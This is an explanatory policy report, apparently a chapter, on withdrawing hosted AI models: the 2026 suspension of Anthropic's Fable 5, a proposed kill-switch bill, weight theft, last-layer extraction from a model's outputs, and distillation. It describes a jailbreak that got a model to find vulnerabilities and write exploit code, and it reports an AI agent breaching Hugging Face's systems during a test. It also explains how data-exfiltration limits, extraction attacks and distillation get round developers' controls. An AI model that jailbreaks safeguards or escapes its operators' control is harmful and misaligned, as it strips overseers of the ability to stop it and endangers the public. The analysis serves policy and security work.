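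On Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes this wording. The letter also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

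According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company disabled both models late that evening, Kahn reported shortly after midnight in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic therefore took less than seven hours to withdraw what it called "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and its other models kept running.

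The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer can't switch off a hosted model for just one group without knowing who belongs to it.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after the general public had been without it for about 19 days.

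Lutnick and Anthropic described the reason differently. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

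Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

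The repair is as relevant to expiry as the shutdown. Anthropic could apply the classifier to all users at once because every request passed through its servers. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights would have no reason to run the classifier.

The suspension rested on an extension of export controls to AI models and access to them, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 doesn't count as "releasing" the technology. The difference between using a model and receiving it is also why the suspension worked, since Fable 5's users had received only answers and Anthropic had no copies to recall.

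### Retirement without deletion

Developers routinely withdraw hosted models, usually with more warning. In January 2025 Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and it did so on 21 July. After that, requests for these models returned an error. Developers usually retire a model because a newer one is better and keeping many old ones available ties up expensive hardware.

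A developer can retire a model and still keep its weights in storage. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value of old models to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences.

A retired model has expired only for its users. Its developer could bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This doesn't matter if the purpose of expiry is to cut off customers who have stopped paying. It matters more if the model is dangerous, because the public depends on the developer's restraint and on the security of the archive. An archived file should be easier to guard than a model that answers millions of requests a day, because it needs no internet connection.

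Deleting the weights would remove that risk if the developer found every backup. It would also prevent anyone from investigating the model later, and outsiders would have trouble confirming that no copy remained.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed making a shutdown capability compulsory. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring certain companies to maintain the technical ability to:

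- stop inference, which means stopping the model from computing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk; and
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving an operation that depends on it to an earlier version. A company that runs the model on its own servers can easily take any of these measures.

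The bill's definition of a "covered entity" fits such companies closely. To qualify, a company must operate the technology, offer it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices.

A company that only published weights for download would probably fall outside this definition, since a download is not much like a hosted service. A thief who ran a stolen copy in private would probably fall outside it too. A large company that hosted a model and also published its weights would be covered, but the bill has no provision on copies outside the company's control.

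Two passages in the bill come close to addressing copied or leaked weights. The first would require the Secretary to update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, how developers make weights available. A later rule might therefore cover publishers of open-weight models, but it couldn't give them a way to stop the copies people had already downloaded. The second counts an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but the bill's list of incidents doesn't include theft of the weights by a person.

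After certain incidents, the Secretary could order a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Users would lose access to the model but the weights would still exist, as with ordinary retirement. Investigators would need the weights to find out what had gone wrong.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the fine could be roughly 15 times that income.

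The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two events. The first is the June suspension, for which it says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The second is a July breach of Hugging Face's systems by an AI agent that OpenAI was testing.

The bill probably would not have covered either event. An emergency order requires an incident such as interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A reported jailbreak that had caused no known harm doesn't clearly qualify. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems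 that companies offer to others.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, a Republican like Lieu's co-sponsor, also backed a kill-switch requirement.

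### Stealing the weights

A hosted model's expiry fails if somebody copies the weights from the servers, and weights do leak, as Meta's and Mistral's have. The RAND report on securing weights sorts defences by the strongest attacker they should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
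| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies' top-priority operations |

The first kind of attacker might spend $1,000 and a few days, and the last might spend up to $1 billion and several years. RAND thought a company couldn't reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. How reliably a developer can enforce expiry therefore depends on who wants the model. Level 3 security might be enough if the developer mainly fears that competitors will use an old model without paying, but not if a foreign intelligence service wants a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

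One defence uses the size of the weights. A prompt and its reply normally take up a few kilobytes, while a large model may take up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. Suppose the developer limits the data that can leave the machines holding the weights to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who has broken in but can use only that connection needs

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 100 days

to copy the whole model, compared with a little over two hours on an unrestricted one-gigabit line. If the developer notices the theft on day 40, the thief has 40% of the file, and a language model with more than half its weights missing is of little use. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind.

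The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the model first. Storing the weights at a quarter of their original precision would cut 100 days to 25, with some loss of quality.

The limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for real answers. If 100 million people each receive 12 kilobytes a day, about 2,000 words, the total is 1.2 terabytes, more than the whole model. A single company-wide limit high enough for those replies would also let someone copy the model within a day, so the developer has to limit each small group of machines separately. With 1,000 groups, each would need to send only about 1.2 gigabytes of replies a day, and copying the model from one group at that rate would take more than two years.

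A thief who controlled many groups could take a different piece from each, so the developer also has to watch for similar activity across them. An employee who walks out with a disk avoids the limit. Limits on outgoing data work best if the weights exist in few places and few people can touch the machines. Both conditions are harder to meet if the developer offers the model through several cloud companies or installs it on customers' premises, even in the sealed hardware described in the previous section.

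### Recovering weights from the answers

A user might also try to work out the weights from the model's outputs, without breaking into the servers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for one layer of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The attack relied on the shape of a language model's last layer. Just before that layer, the model summarises the text so far in a list of *h* numbers, typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to give a score for every fragment of text in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 fragments or more. In symbols,

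*z* = *Wg*,

where *g* is the list of *h* numbers, *W* is the table and *z* is the much longer list of scores.

The scores can't vary independently, because a long list of them is computed from a short list of numbers. In a tiny model with *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of three words, suppose the first two scores equal the two numbers in *g*, and the third is their sum. A user who sees scores of 2, 3 and 5, then 4, 1 and 5, then 6, 2 and 8, will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. The user then knows that the three scores are computed from only two numbers, and knows something about how the table combines them.

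Carlini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to thousands of outputs. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a transformation that the scores alone don't determine. They estimated that doing the same for the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack depended on detailed information about the scores, so OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

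The result was striking because developers had assumed that the interface kept all the weights private. But the attack exposed only the last layer, which is not a working copy of the model. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a summary of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000, that layer has about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. The earlier layers do most of the computation, and the linear relationship that exposed the last layer doesn't extend to them. A method for recovering a complete large language model through the interface would seriously threaten hosted expiry, but the 2024 attack was far from achieving that.

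### Training another model on the answers

A user can get the model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that distillation also has many legitimate uses. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

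Someone who wants a model that is good at mathematics can send a hosted model a large collection of problems, discard the bad answers and fine-tune their own model on the rest. Their model learns to solve similar problems in similar ways, but it may remain much weaker in areas the collection didn't cover.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, published a joint warning about distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say the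 Chinese government likely knew.

In a claim that relates directly to the June suspension, the agencies write that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its own model, Kimi-K3. If so, some of Fable 5's capabilities now exist in a model that Anthropic can't switch off.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several months after R1 came out. The agencies might mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't fit the dates in their advisory. American developers support the agencies' broader claim, though they also have an interest in it. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account,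 which one busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

Limits on outgoing data hardly affect distillation, because the developer sells the model's answers and has to send them to customers. A billion tokens of English text take up only about 4 gigabytes.

A distilled model does not inherit a date check that runs on the developer's server, because it has its own weights and runs on its owner's machines. If the developer retires the original, nobody can collect more answers from it, but the saved answers and the model trained on them remain. Even a date rule trained into the original's weights would carry over only if the training answers demonstrated it. Answers collected before the deadline would contain no refusals triggered by the date, and the person training the new model could discard any refusals collected afterwards.

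The same applies to other safeguards. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that distillation can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was mainly concerned with political neutrality, but a model trained only on helpful answers would be unlikely to learn any of the original's refusals.

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' advice. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The developer can then vary its answers to suspected distillers, show them less of the model's reasoning, or quietly send their requests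 to a weaker model.

The last measure could also harm innocent users. A university group running a large automated experiment may look much like a distiller, and if the developer quietly gave it a weaker model, it could publish results about the wrong model. Better identity checks would reduce such mistakes but require users to give up more privacy. The agencies also describe resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, so distillers often just switch to another account when one is banned.

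Expiry limits distillation mainly by shortening the time available for it. Someone who needs a billion tokens and can collect 10 million a day without attracting attention would need 100 days. If the developer withdrew the model after a month, that person would have less than a third of the time they need. But few customers would want to build on a model that was withdrawn so soon.

### What users give up

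Users of a hosted model have to send their data to the developer's servers. If a hospital wants a summary of a patient's record, it has to send the record, and the developer may keep a copy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. Confidential computing can hide a customer's data from the server's operator, as it does in Cohere's service, but it may make misuse harder for the developer to investigate.

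Users also depend on the developer's continuing permission. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening, without notice, because of a dispute they weren't part of. Axios reported that the loss of both models hampered the cyber capabilities of American allies. A customer with a local copy could have carried on using it. But that independence also makes a local copy hard to expire, so a developer can't give customers full independence and still reliably shut the model off.

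Customers can prepare by keeping a second supplier or a local open-weight model as a backup. This costs money, and a program built around one model's behavior may need weeks of testing with another. Moving dependent operations to an earlier version, as the AI Kill Switch Act suggests, would help only if that version was still running.

Researchers need the same model to repeat an experiment. If a paper reports that a hosted model made a certain mistake in 30% of cases, nobody outside the company can check the figure after the company retires the model. Even before then, the developer may change the filters around the model. Anthropic's new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, so someone who ran the same test on Fable 5 on 11 June and 2 July could have got different results from the same weights.

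Some experiments are impossible on a hosted model even before it is retired. Stanford researchers shifted a model's sense of the current year by editing its layers, which they could do only because they had the weights. A developer that preserves retired models could let approved researchers use them later, which would prevent some of the loss without bringing back the public service.

### How a leaked copy ages

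If the weights leak, the developer may still hope that the copy will become obsolete, and in one sense this happens quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. A thief who stole a leading model on its release day could therefore expect a comparable one to be freely available about four months later.

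This makes slow theft less rewarding. A thief who started the 100-day copy described above on release day would have only about three weeks of that lead left when it finished. A commercial developer might find this reassuring, since a customer who refused to renew a one-year licence could probably download a model at least as good.

But four months is an estimate of the lag in general capability, and the lag may be much longer for a particular skill. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. If the agencies are right about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag, and a stolen copy would then keep its advantage for longer.

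A leaked copy keeps its abilities even as other models catch up. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A leaked copy would be just as good at this in 2030 as in 2026. By then, defenders will have fixed many of the flaws it could find and will have better models of their own, but hospitals, factories and water companies often run old software for a decade or more. Newer hardware would also let more people run the copy.

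Once open models are as capable as a leaked model, the leak adds less danger because an attacker could use an open model instead. The danger remains, though, since the attacker can now use either.
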